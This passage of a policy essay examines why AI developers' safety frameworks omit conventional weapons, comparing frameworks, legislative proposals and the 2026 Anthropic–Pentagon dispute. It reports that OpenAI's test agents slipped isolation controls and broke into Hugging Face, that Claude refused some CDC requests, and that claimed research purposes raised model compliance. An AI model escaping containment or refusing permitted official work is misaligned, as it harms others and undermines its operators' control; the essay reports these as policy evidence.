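Economic damage is another way to reach OpenAI's bar. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities and shut down about 5.7 million barrels a day, roughly half the country's output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, although the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran. At $60 a barrel, the lost oil was worth about $340 million a day. At that rate it would have taken about 19 months to lose $200 billion, and Saudi Arabia restored most of its production within weeks. (This leaves out the effect of higher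 oil prices on everyone else.)

An attack on an electrical grid, which two chatbots suggested in the GAO's tests, might do more damage. The North American blackout of 2003, which began by accident, cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. That is well above the damage threshold in SB 53 and far below OpenAI's.

Novelty depends on what the model contributes. Islamic State was dropping grenades from small drones in Iraq by 2017, so advice on doing the same would not be novel. A model would provide a new capability if it let a dozen people direct hundreds of drones without pilots. It is uncertain whether such an attack could kill thousands, because small drones carry small charges and defenders are getting better at stopping them. The harm would be immediate, so it would meet the speed criterion.

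On present evidence, a drone attack is probably not severe enough to meet the criterion, though this is less clear than for a bombing and could change as the technology improves. The focus on catastrophe can justify leaving drones out of OpenAI's tracked categories, but it is a poor reason to leave them out of the research categories too.

### A state that speeds up its weapons research

Suppose a government uses a model to develop better missiles several years sooner than it otherwise could. Wars fought mostly with conventional weapons regularly kill far more people than OpenAI's definition requires. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 237,000 deaths from organized violence in 2022, most of them in Ethiopia and Ukraine. Conventional weapons can also kill quickly. American bombers killed around 100,000 people when they dropped incendiaries on Tokyo on the night of March 9, 1945.

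Better weapons do not necessarily cause more deaths, since more accurate missiles may spare civilians and stronger defenses may deter an invasion. But OpenAI asks only for a plausible threat model that leads to severe harm, and it is plausible that a country would attack because it had suddenly gained a military advantage.

Defenders of the omission have a better argument on novelty, because states have fought wars on this scale without AI. But novelty again depends on the actor and the cost. If a model helped a poor country gain precise long-range missiles, that could count as novel, while the same help to the United States might not.

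Speed is the hardest criterion to apply because it depends on the outcome being considered. A war kills people as soon as it starts, but when the outcome is faster research, years may pass before a factory produces the weapon, and in that time rivals can build defenses, impose sanctions or negotiate. A developer could reasonably say that the harm from faster research is neither immediate nor beyond remedy.

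OpenAI is less strict about its own field, though. It tracks AI self-improvement because it could cause a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", with harms OpenAI calls hard to predict and potentially irremediable. Faster weapons research could also be hard to track, since states keep it secret, and its consequences could be just as hard to predict. Anthropic argues that faster AI research could speed up every other danger. That is a good reason to put AI research first, but it doesn't mean weapons research is too small a danger to track.

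OpenAI also recognizes that states' weapons can be part of a catastrophe, because its Critical threshold for cybersecurity is partly about attackers who hack into military systems. Anthropic names weapons development in its own table of thresholds, so it could hardly claim that rapid progress in weapons development would be too minor for its framework.

The catastrophe argument is therefore weak for states, where the commercial explanation is strongest. Some developers may plausibly have left state programs out of their original frameworks because they were thinking about terrorists and pandemics and never considered them. That is harder to believe of Anthropic since February 2026, when the company wrote about the subject.

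### Explosives

American institutions disagree about whether explosives belong with weapons of mass destruction. The armed forces often add high-yield explosives to CBRN to form CBRNE. Federal criminal law defines almost any bomb or grenade as a weapon of mass destruction. Under that law, prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using weapons of mass destruction, for an attack in which the bombs killed three people.

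Developers also group explosives with CBRN weapons when they write rules for users. Anthropic revised its usage policy in 2025 to prohibit help with high-yield explosives alongside CBRN weapons. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, explicitly including conventional ones. Neither company used this grouping in its capability thresholds, which fits the catastrophe argument quite well.

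In a TIME article, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) dispute this way of drawing the line. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity policy. They think AI safety has become too focused on a lone terrorist who makes a virus, and that developers pay too little attention to terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. They write that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks.

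One of their arguments is that building a bomb takes different steps from growing a virus, so a developer can learn little about a model's ability to help with explosives from its results on biology tests. This is already a problem for OpenAI's use of biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, and it would be a greater one if OpenAI extended them to explosives.

Another argument is that someone who asks a chatbot about explosives today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", so a company that responds only to signs of the worst disasters could miss the preparations. This is a good reason not to ignore small attacks. But a company would catch a rehearsal by monitoring how people use its models, which it can do under a usage policy without a capability threshold.

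Hersman and Nelson also write that companies committed at Seoul to reducing risks from explosives as well as CBRN weapons. But the commitments do not mention explosives, so developers have not broken a specific promise by leaving explosives out of their frameworks.

Developers seem to train their models to refuse such requests. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models refused about 80 percent of prompts about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Across all topics, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research instead of stating a harmful purpose. Of the 27 models, 23 had open weights, so these averages are a poor guide to the companies that sell closed models to armed forces.

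The commercial incentives around explosives may even favor testing. Hersman and Nelson suspect that companies made safety commitments partly because they feared legal liability. If a chatbot helped a bomber, the victims could sue its developer, which would be in a better position if it could show that it had looked for the danger and taken precautions. But its lawyers might also worry about a case in which a test found the danger and the company released the model anyway.

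## Comparing dates, developers and risk domains

All four explanations account for some of the missing thresholds, so the most useful evidence is where their predictions differ. If commercial incentives are the main cause, developers should cover fewer weapons as their military business grows, and authors with nothing to sell should list more risks. The other explanations give much less reason to expect either pattern.

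| Explanation | Dates | Other developers and public bodies | Other risk domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentives | Coverage of weapons narrows once a developer sells to armed forces or expects to | Authors without defense business list conventional weapons more often | Developers avoid thresholds for other abilities that armed forces buy |
| Government authority | Military sales make no difference | Public bodies leave military AI to defense ministries, but may list weapons in private hands | Developers avoid other activities that states lawfully conduct |
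| Measurement difficulty | Thresholds follow good tests | Governments, which employ weapons experts, list more than companies do | Domains with good tests have thresholds, whoever the customers are |
| Focus on catastrophe | The gap exists from the start | Anyone worried about mass casualties leaves out conventional weapons | The deadliest domains have thresholds, whoever the customers are |

If nearly every developer leaves conventional weapons out, that will be evidence against the commercial-incentives explanation, but it won't tell us much about which of the other explanations is right.

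### Which came first

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks before they had any known defense agreement. Google had worked for the Pentagon years earlier.

| Developer | First framework | Permission for military work | First known defense agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | June 2024: exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies | November 2024: partnership with Palantir and Amazon |
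| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | January 10, 2024: end of its ban on military use | December 2024: partnership with Anduril |
| Google | May 17, 2024 | No general ban; a pledge against weapons work from June 2018 to February 4, 2025 | 2017: Project Maven |

Anthropic's exceptions let the agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, but still forbade them to use it to design or use weapons. Five months later, Anthropic joined Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which makes software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, in offering Claude to American defense agencies. The first Responsible Scaling Policy had come out almost fourteen months before that offer, so existing defense revenue cannot explain why the policy left out conventional weapons.

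The interval was much shorter at OpenAI. Its usage policy had banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It removed the military ban 23 days after publishing its framework, but kept a rule against developing or using weapons. OpenAI was presumably already discussing the change when it finished the framework, so the hope of military revenue could have influenced the contents. But it had chosen its risk categories by October 26, 2023, when it introduced the team behind the framework and listed persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomous replication. The December framework had nearly the same four. If hopes of military sales explain the omission, OpenAI must have had them by that October, when its usage policy still banned military use.

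All of these companies had some contact with the Pentagon before any of them had a framework. In August 2023, its research agency, DARPA, announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would support a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The contest was about defending civilian software and can't have brought in much money, but it may have led the companies to see the Pentagon as a possible customer. We can't rule out that they expected military sales, because a company need not write down such an expectation and almost any contact with an armed force could count as evidence of it.

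Of the three companies, only Google could have had military revenue before it had a safety framework. It worked on Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, until staff protests led it to let the contract lapse. In June 2018 it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle shares in a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

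Google had defense revenue when Google DeepMind published its framework, but Google's weapons pledge was still in force. A threshold for weapons design would have restricted work the company had already promised not to do, so that revenue doesn't explain the original omission well.

Commercial incentives may better explain why the omission lasted than why it began. On February 4, 2025, Google withdrew its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, and Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework. The new version extended the weapons thresholds from biology to all CBRN weapons but left out conventional ones. A conventional-weapons threshold therefore became potentially costly to Google on the same day it had an easy opportunity to add one. But Google had not added one earlier, when it would have cost little, so we can't say that the policy change made the difference.

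Three other companies had defense ties before they published frameworks. Meta allowed American defense agencies to use its Llama models in November 2024 and published its framework in February 2025. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs the same month, more than two years after they won shares of the cloud contract. If military revenue had caused companies to omit conventional weapons, we might expect these later frameworks to cover fewer weapons than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI wrote before they had defense agreements. Meta's does, since it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, but Microsoft's and Amazon's cover all four CBRN types. None of the five companies included conventional weapons, whether its framework or its defense work came first.

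Nor have developers consistently narrowed their coverage as their military business grew. Anthropic added its threshold for state CBRN programs nearly five months after the Palantir partnership. One of the dangers it had in mind, according to the text that METR reproduces, was "novel weapons design". (It dropped this threshold in February 2026, the month its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head.)

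OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons looks more suspicious. In January 2025 it agreed to supply models to the American national laboratories, including for work on nuclear security, and in April it moved nuclear weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories. The timing is consistent with a commercial explanation. The January agreement also casts doubt on OpenAI's stated reason, that nobody can study nuclear risk fully outside a classified setting, because it provided for OpenAI researchers with security clearances to advise on safety. But clearances would not have let them publish the results, and a company that wanted to suppress the subject would be unlikely to promise to keep researching it.

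### Developers without Pentagon contracts

Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, have safety frameworks but no known contracts with the American armed forces. According to METR, Magic's framework covers cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication and biological weapons. Naver's covers loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as an example. METR does not list conventional weapons for either company.

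Naver is the weaker case. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in Naver's, so we can't learn much from its lack of one for conventional weapons. Naver could also sell to South Korea's armed forces. Magic does have thresholds, and it promised to develop detailed tests for the four threats in its framework before deploying frontier coding models. But because Magic sells coding tools, it may never have had reason to think about conventional weapons.

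The frontier safety framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, covers only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. G42 has no known Pentagon contract, but its chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, so the company cannot be assumed to be free of military interests.

With so few cases, chance could easily explain the result. If a developer with no defense business had a one-in-three chance of listing conventional weapons, the probability that Magic and Naver would both omit them would be (2/3)² = 4/9, or 44 percent. This calculation assumes the two companies chose independently, which is doubtful because both published their frameworks in 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had set the pattern.

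Copying has become even easier since then. METR (2025) provides a template framework with sample wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the EU code and partly on METR's comparison of existing frameworks. METR does not claim that the template is enough to make the risks acceptable, but a company that uses it will start from the same list of risks as its predecessors. Twelve frameworks with the same omission are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve separate decisions would be.

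Developers also make little effort to look for risks outside the familiar categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks and concentrated on predefined categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. This weakness could keep conventional weapons out of the frameworks indefinitely, whether or not a company sells to armed forces.

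Anthropic provides another comparison because the Pentagon cut ties with it in March 2026. Three months later, Anthropic published proposals for regulating AI, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. They would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The proposals' four categories of risk did not include conventional weapons.

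Anthropic later turned the proposals into a draft bill. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, so the government could not use this power to block a model that helped someone bomb a stadium with conventional explosives.

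After the Pentagon shut it out, Anthropic had a commercial reason to add conventional weapons to the bill, since the burden would have fallen mainly on rivals that still had military contracts. It did not do so, but it may have hoped to win back its government customers. Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic was suing to block the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that the designation was damaging its business.

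Developers that do sell to the Pentagon have supported an equally short list. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund and the American government would back. It would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deception risks up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Hassabis wants the tests to become mandatory for the American market once they prove effective. If they became mandatory and the list stayed the same, companies would have even less reason to test for anything else.

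### Authors with nothing to sell

Most public bodies have drawn up similar lists, even though they have no AI models to sell. The European code of practice names four risks, and conventional weapons are not among them. Independent experts led the drafting, although AI companies commented on it. The code also supports a law that excludes purely military systems, which gave the experts a reason not to cover armed forces.

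The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has no such exclusion. When it took its present name in February 2025, the British government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, but did not mention conventional weapons. A shortage of experts can't be the whole reason for this omission, because the government also said that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, whose staff know a great deal about explosives and missiles.

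American legislators have proposed several lists of their own. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and two other senators set out a plan to deal with catastrophic risks because they feared that terrorists or hostile states might use AI models to cause widespread harm, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Framework Would Address Extreme AI Risks*. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* describes a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit to a federal testing program. Todd Young and Mark Kelly want the National Security Agency to help protect advanced models from theft, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*. The most recent proposal came from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, on October 7, 2026, and is covered in MeriTalk's *Cantwell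 Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

| Senators | Risks or abilities listed |
|---|---|
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming by AI systems, erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets |
| Young and Kelly | Cyber operations, CBRN, autonomy, persuasion, self-improvement |
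| Cantwell | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, agents that escape from test environments |

Only Hawley and Blumenthal use wording broad enough to cover conventional weapons, since a foreign adversary could "weaponize" a model by using it to design drones. The omission is most surprising in the Young and Kelly list, which concerns models that would severely harm national security if stolen, because a hostile state would presumably want to steal a model that could design missiles.

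Cantwell had access to recent evidence about conventional weapons. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026), published seventeen days before her framework, summarized Anthropic's September report on misuse. Blackburn, a Republican senator, wrote that users in China, Russia and Yemen had tried to develop conventional weapons with the company's models, and that a group linked to Iran had used Claude to target American warships. A threshold aimed at users like these would not have cost Anthropic any Pentagon sales. Yet neither the company's draft bill nor Cantwell's framework names the risk.

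An unsigned American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is a harder test of the commercial explanation. It accuses AI companies of too often serving "their bottom line" instead of public safety, so it probably did not come from the industry. Under the proposal, federal agencies, including the defense and intelligence agencies, would set a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards for each level. The scale, which the proposal compares to the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

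Its author had certainly thought about military AI. A separate part of the proposal would require risk assessments and independent testing before armed forces use AI in high-risk missions, much as they test new weapons. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks and serious incidents, and could face penalties for hiding them. So a critic of the companies, with the Pentagon's purchases in mind, still put military AI under procurement rules and not on the hazard scale. This is what we would expect if people see conventional arms as a matter for governments. (One ambiguity is that federal criminal law counts most bombs as weapons of mass destruction, and the proposal doesn't say whether its scale would too.)

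Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would also restrict how AI is used, regardless of how capable the model is. Newsmax reports that it would forbid the Pentagon to deploy weapons that can kill without human authorization and would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Legislators who worry about military AI seem to focus much more on restricting the armed forces than on testing models.

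In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency center published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which appears to name missiles alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It warns that terrorists and extremists could learn from AI how to make and use these weapons. Chinese export controls have long grouped missile technology with the other three, partly because missiles can carry them, so missiles may be on the list more as delivery systems than as weapons of conventional war. The framework is guidance and sets no thresholds that developers must test against. Still, it shows that people listing AI dangers can easily think of missiles, and that a government with its own military AI programs may be willing to name them.

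The US government's TRAINS Taskforce also listed conventional military capabilities, so both exceptions came from governments. This partly fits the measurement explanation, because governments employ people who understand weapons.

These lists are evidence against a purely commercial explanation, but weaker evidence than their number suggests. The people who wrote them read one another's work and the companies' frameworks. Governments don't sell AI models, but many want military AI. A legislature that hopes its armed forces will have the world's best missile designers may not want a public measure of how much an American model helps with missiles. That motive would be political rather than commercial, but it could lead to the same omission.

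### Cyber capability

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also buy cyber capability, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have models available to the American military. Yet all three companies cover cyber in their current frameworks. If developers avoided thresholds for whatever these customers pay for, they should also have left out cyber thresholds.

The threshold has also affected a valuable product. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical cyber level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. After classifying Astra as Critical on September 1, OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organizations and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

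OpenAI was cautious partly because of the threshold and partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before. But the break-in happened during cyber testing. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their cyber abilities fully, and that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. Testing an ability that OpenAI also sells therefore led to a serious security failure, and the company continued testing afterward.

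Anthropic fits the commercial prediction better, since its current framework has no cyber threshold. However, its draft bill would let the government block a model because of cyberattack risk, which would be an odd proposal from a company trying to protect its sales of cyber tools.

The commercial explanation can still hold if cyber differs from weapons in ways that matter to a seller. One difference is that cyber defence has a large civilian market, and missile design has nothing comparable. Banks, hospitals and software companies all need to defend themselves, so a developer can restrict its most capable model to trusted customers and still have plenty of them. OpenAI asks governments to "catalyze investment in cybersecurity" and to require companies to secure the systems they control, and both measures would increase demand for what it sells.

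Developers and their ordinary customers are also among the likely victims of a cyberattack, as Hugging Face has been. A company that sells AI to banks has a strong interest in making sure its own model doesn't steal from them. It has much less reason to fear that better missiles will hurt a customer's business.

Governments have also shown interest in the results of cyber tests. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed a framework for evaluating cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. The column argues that the arrangement's real use is to give the government a head start, and that early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities could be strategically valuable. If so, testing can please a military customer as long as the results stay private. The same could be true of tests for weapons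 design, so fear of offending the Pentagon is a poor reason for a developer not to run them, though it may be a reason not to publish a threshold.

The comparison also supports the measurement explanation. An evaluator can give a model access to a computer system with known flaws and record whether the model breaks in. This test requires neither secret knowledge nor hundreds of volunteers. The catastrophe explanation fits less well, because cyberattacks have killed far fewer people than bombs. They can, however, do enormous economic damage, which OpenAI counts as severe harm.

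The claim that developers don't set thresholds for things armed forces buy is therefore wrong. It could still be true that developers avoid thresholds for abilities that almost nobody except armed forces and their suppliers would pay for. Nuclear weapons design is the closest existing test of this narrower claim, because only a few governments can lawfully buy help with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped their nuclear thresholds after they began working with national security agencies, which fits the narrower claim, but Google DeepMind has kept one while its parent company sells to the Pentagon. With only three companies, the pattern could easily be chance. A company could also have dropped its threshold because nuclear knowledge is secret, which is the reason OpenAI gave.

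## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon (now called the Department of War by the administration) made Anthropic choose between its defense business and two rules on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic kept the rules, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and defense contractors. The dispute is the closest thing to a direct test of whether defense revenue decides a developer's policy, although the rules were contractual use limits, not capability thresholds.

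### The demand for all lawful uses

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, provides much of the public record and sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce either limit technically, because it could not see what the military asked Claude.

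The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security problem. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement. In fall 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

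Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human supervision, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. The company also said that dropping these two restrictions would contradict its values.

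Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

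### The order and the designation

On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

He signed the formal designations on March 3, under two different laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had justified them in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government stopped relying on the claim that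 the company could interfere during an operation.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the full set of restrictions took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other military-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars."

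### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and won one case.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
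| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Court's view of why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. She pointed out that days before making the designations, Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential. On March 4, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

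The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority did not think the law required malice, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

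Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that, in the majority's view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing to the model afterward. That reasoning applies to training as well as contract terms, so it is relevant to what a threshold might cost a developer.

The second designation remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because the circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive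 in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

Anthropic has meanwhile sold more to the rest of government. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced an agreement on October 27 with the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies. The agreement gives federal, state and local bodies a 40 percent discount with no minimum spend. Anthropic says that about 500 government organizations use Claude and that the discount will save them an estimated $1 billion. If so, they would pay about $1.5 billion after the discount, though Anthropic does not say over what period. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that the agreement does not overturn the Pentagon's designation.

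### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement on February 27, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. It stated three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI claimed that its deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

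The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than its stated limits, which seemed to be the ones the Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

Critics focused on the words "department policy". The guest post in Astral Codex Ten argues that a contract tied to lawful use lets the Pentagon change the terms by changing its own rules, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's head of national security work replied that the company meant the law as it stood when the contract was signed. According to the post, a court would probably not interpret it that way. The concern became more practical in June, when the White House told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

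Another objection was that the law lets agencies buy personal data from companies and search it as they like. OpenAI soon improved this part of the contract. According to OpenAI, the added clause prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Because of the word "deliberate", the clause may still not cover data that agencies collect on Americans incidentally while watching foreigners.

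Anthropic had struggled with similar wording. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the Pentagon wanted to promise human oversight "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers considered a loophole. He believes that the two sides had probably found acceptable language on autonomous weapons and that the last obstacle was the analysis of bulk data on Americans. His account relies partly on private sources. If he is right, the talks failed over surveillance, so they are even weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would react to a weapons threshold.

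Other developers had conceded more. Before the February break, Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI also accepted the clause, but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its normal refusals. This fits the contract record from The Intercept (2026), in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates", wording OpenAI says it rejected. A military customer can object to a model's trained refusals as well as to the developer's contract terms.

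### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic knew about Hegseth's threat when it refused, and it was risking, at a minimum, an agreement worth up to $200 million. It later said that "multiple billions" in revenue were in danger, which is at least ten times as much if the phrase means $2 billion or more. A company that let its military customers set its policy would have accepted the clause, so the dispute is good evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, that a developer adopts only the safety rules the Pentagon is willing to pay for.

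The dispute is weaker evidence against a more moderate version of the commercial explanation. Anthropic gave way on most of its restrictions and held out on two, which could mean it traded safety for revenue up to a point. It also had business reasons to refuse. Its reputation for caution helps it hire researchers and sell to civilian customers, and it could have lost some of both by giving in.

The losses also seem to have been smaller than Anthropic feared. A preliminary injunction on March 26 blocked the most damaging measures, including Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. By November the company had gone public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic could not have counted on any of this in February, so the refusal was no less risky when it was made. But rivals have now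 seen a company survive such a refusal.

We can also infer little from Anthropic's choice about OpenAI, Google or xAI, which all accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. If defense revenue influences some developers more than others, Anthropic is probably among the least influenced.

### What a threshold might cost

Other developers could draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Anthropic objected to two uses of its models, and the government threatened revenue far beyond the disputed contract. Even a company with little military business has a reason not to set a conventional-weapons threshold if doing so could bring a similar penalty. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

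The D.C. Circuit's decision gives that fear some legal basis. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The majority cited Claude's refusals and training, and developers often respond to a model crossing a capability threshold by training it to refuse. A working weapons threshold could therefore create the kind of evidence the court accepted.

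Safeguards that Anthropic adopted because of a capability threshold may already have helped the government to justify a penalty. Judge Lin describes an incident in 2025 when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model instead of the government version. This is probably the incident that the D.C. Circuit cited. The refusals may have come from those safeguards, which included filters against help with biological weapons that Anthropic had begun using that year. A disease agency could easily set them off. But Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, which suggests that a developer can keep such safeguards for the public and adjust them for official users.

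Under either court's account of the Pentagon's motive, a company could adopt a conventional-weapons threshold without doing what prompted the Pentagon to act against Anthropic. If Lin is right that the government was punishing public criticism, a company could adopt a threshold without criticizing anyone. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the cause was a refused contract term, a threshold that exempted the American military would not involve such a refusal. A cautious executive might still doubt that officials would respect either distinction.

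The government reacted differently when Anthropic restricted a model because of its capabilities. In April 2026, the company limited its Mythos model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Lin's order, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Officials wanted access to the model and did not treat the company's caution as defiance.

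The penalty also came too late to explain most of the gap. Developers had already left conventional weapons out of their frameworks for more than two years, while the Pentagon was praising Claude and accepting Anthropic's limits. Fear of a similar designation could have discouraged developers from adding thresholds only since February 2026.

### What the two limits covered

The two limits concerned how a customer used Claude, not what Claude was able to do. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both, that would not have given Anthropic a test of whether Claude could help with missiles or drones.

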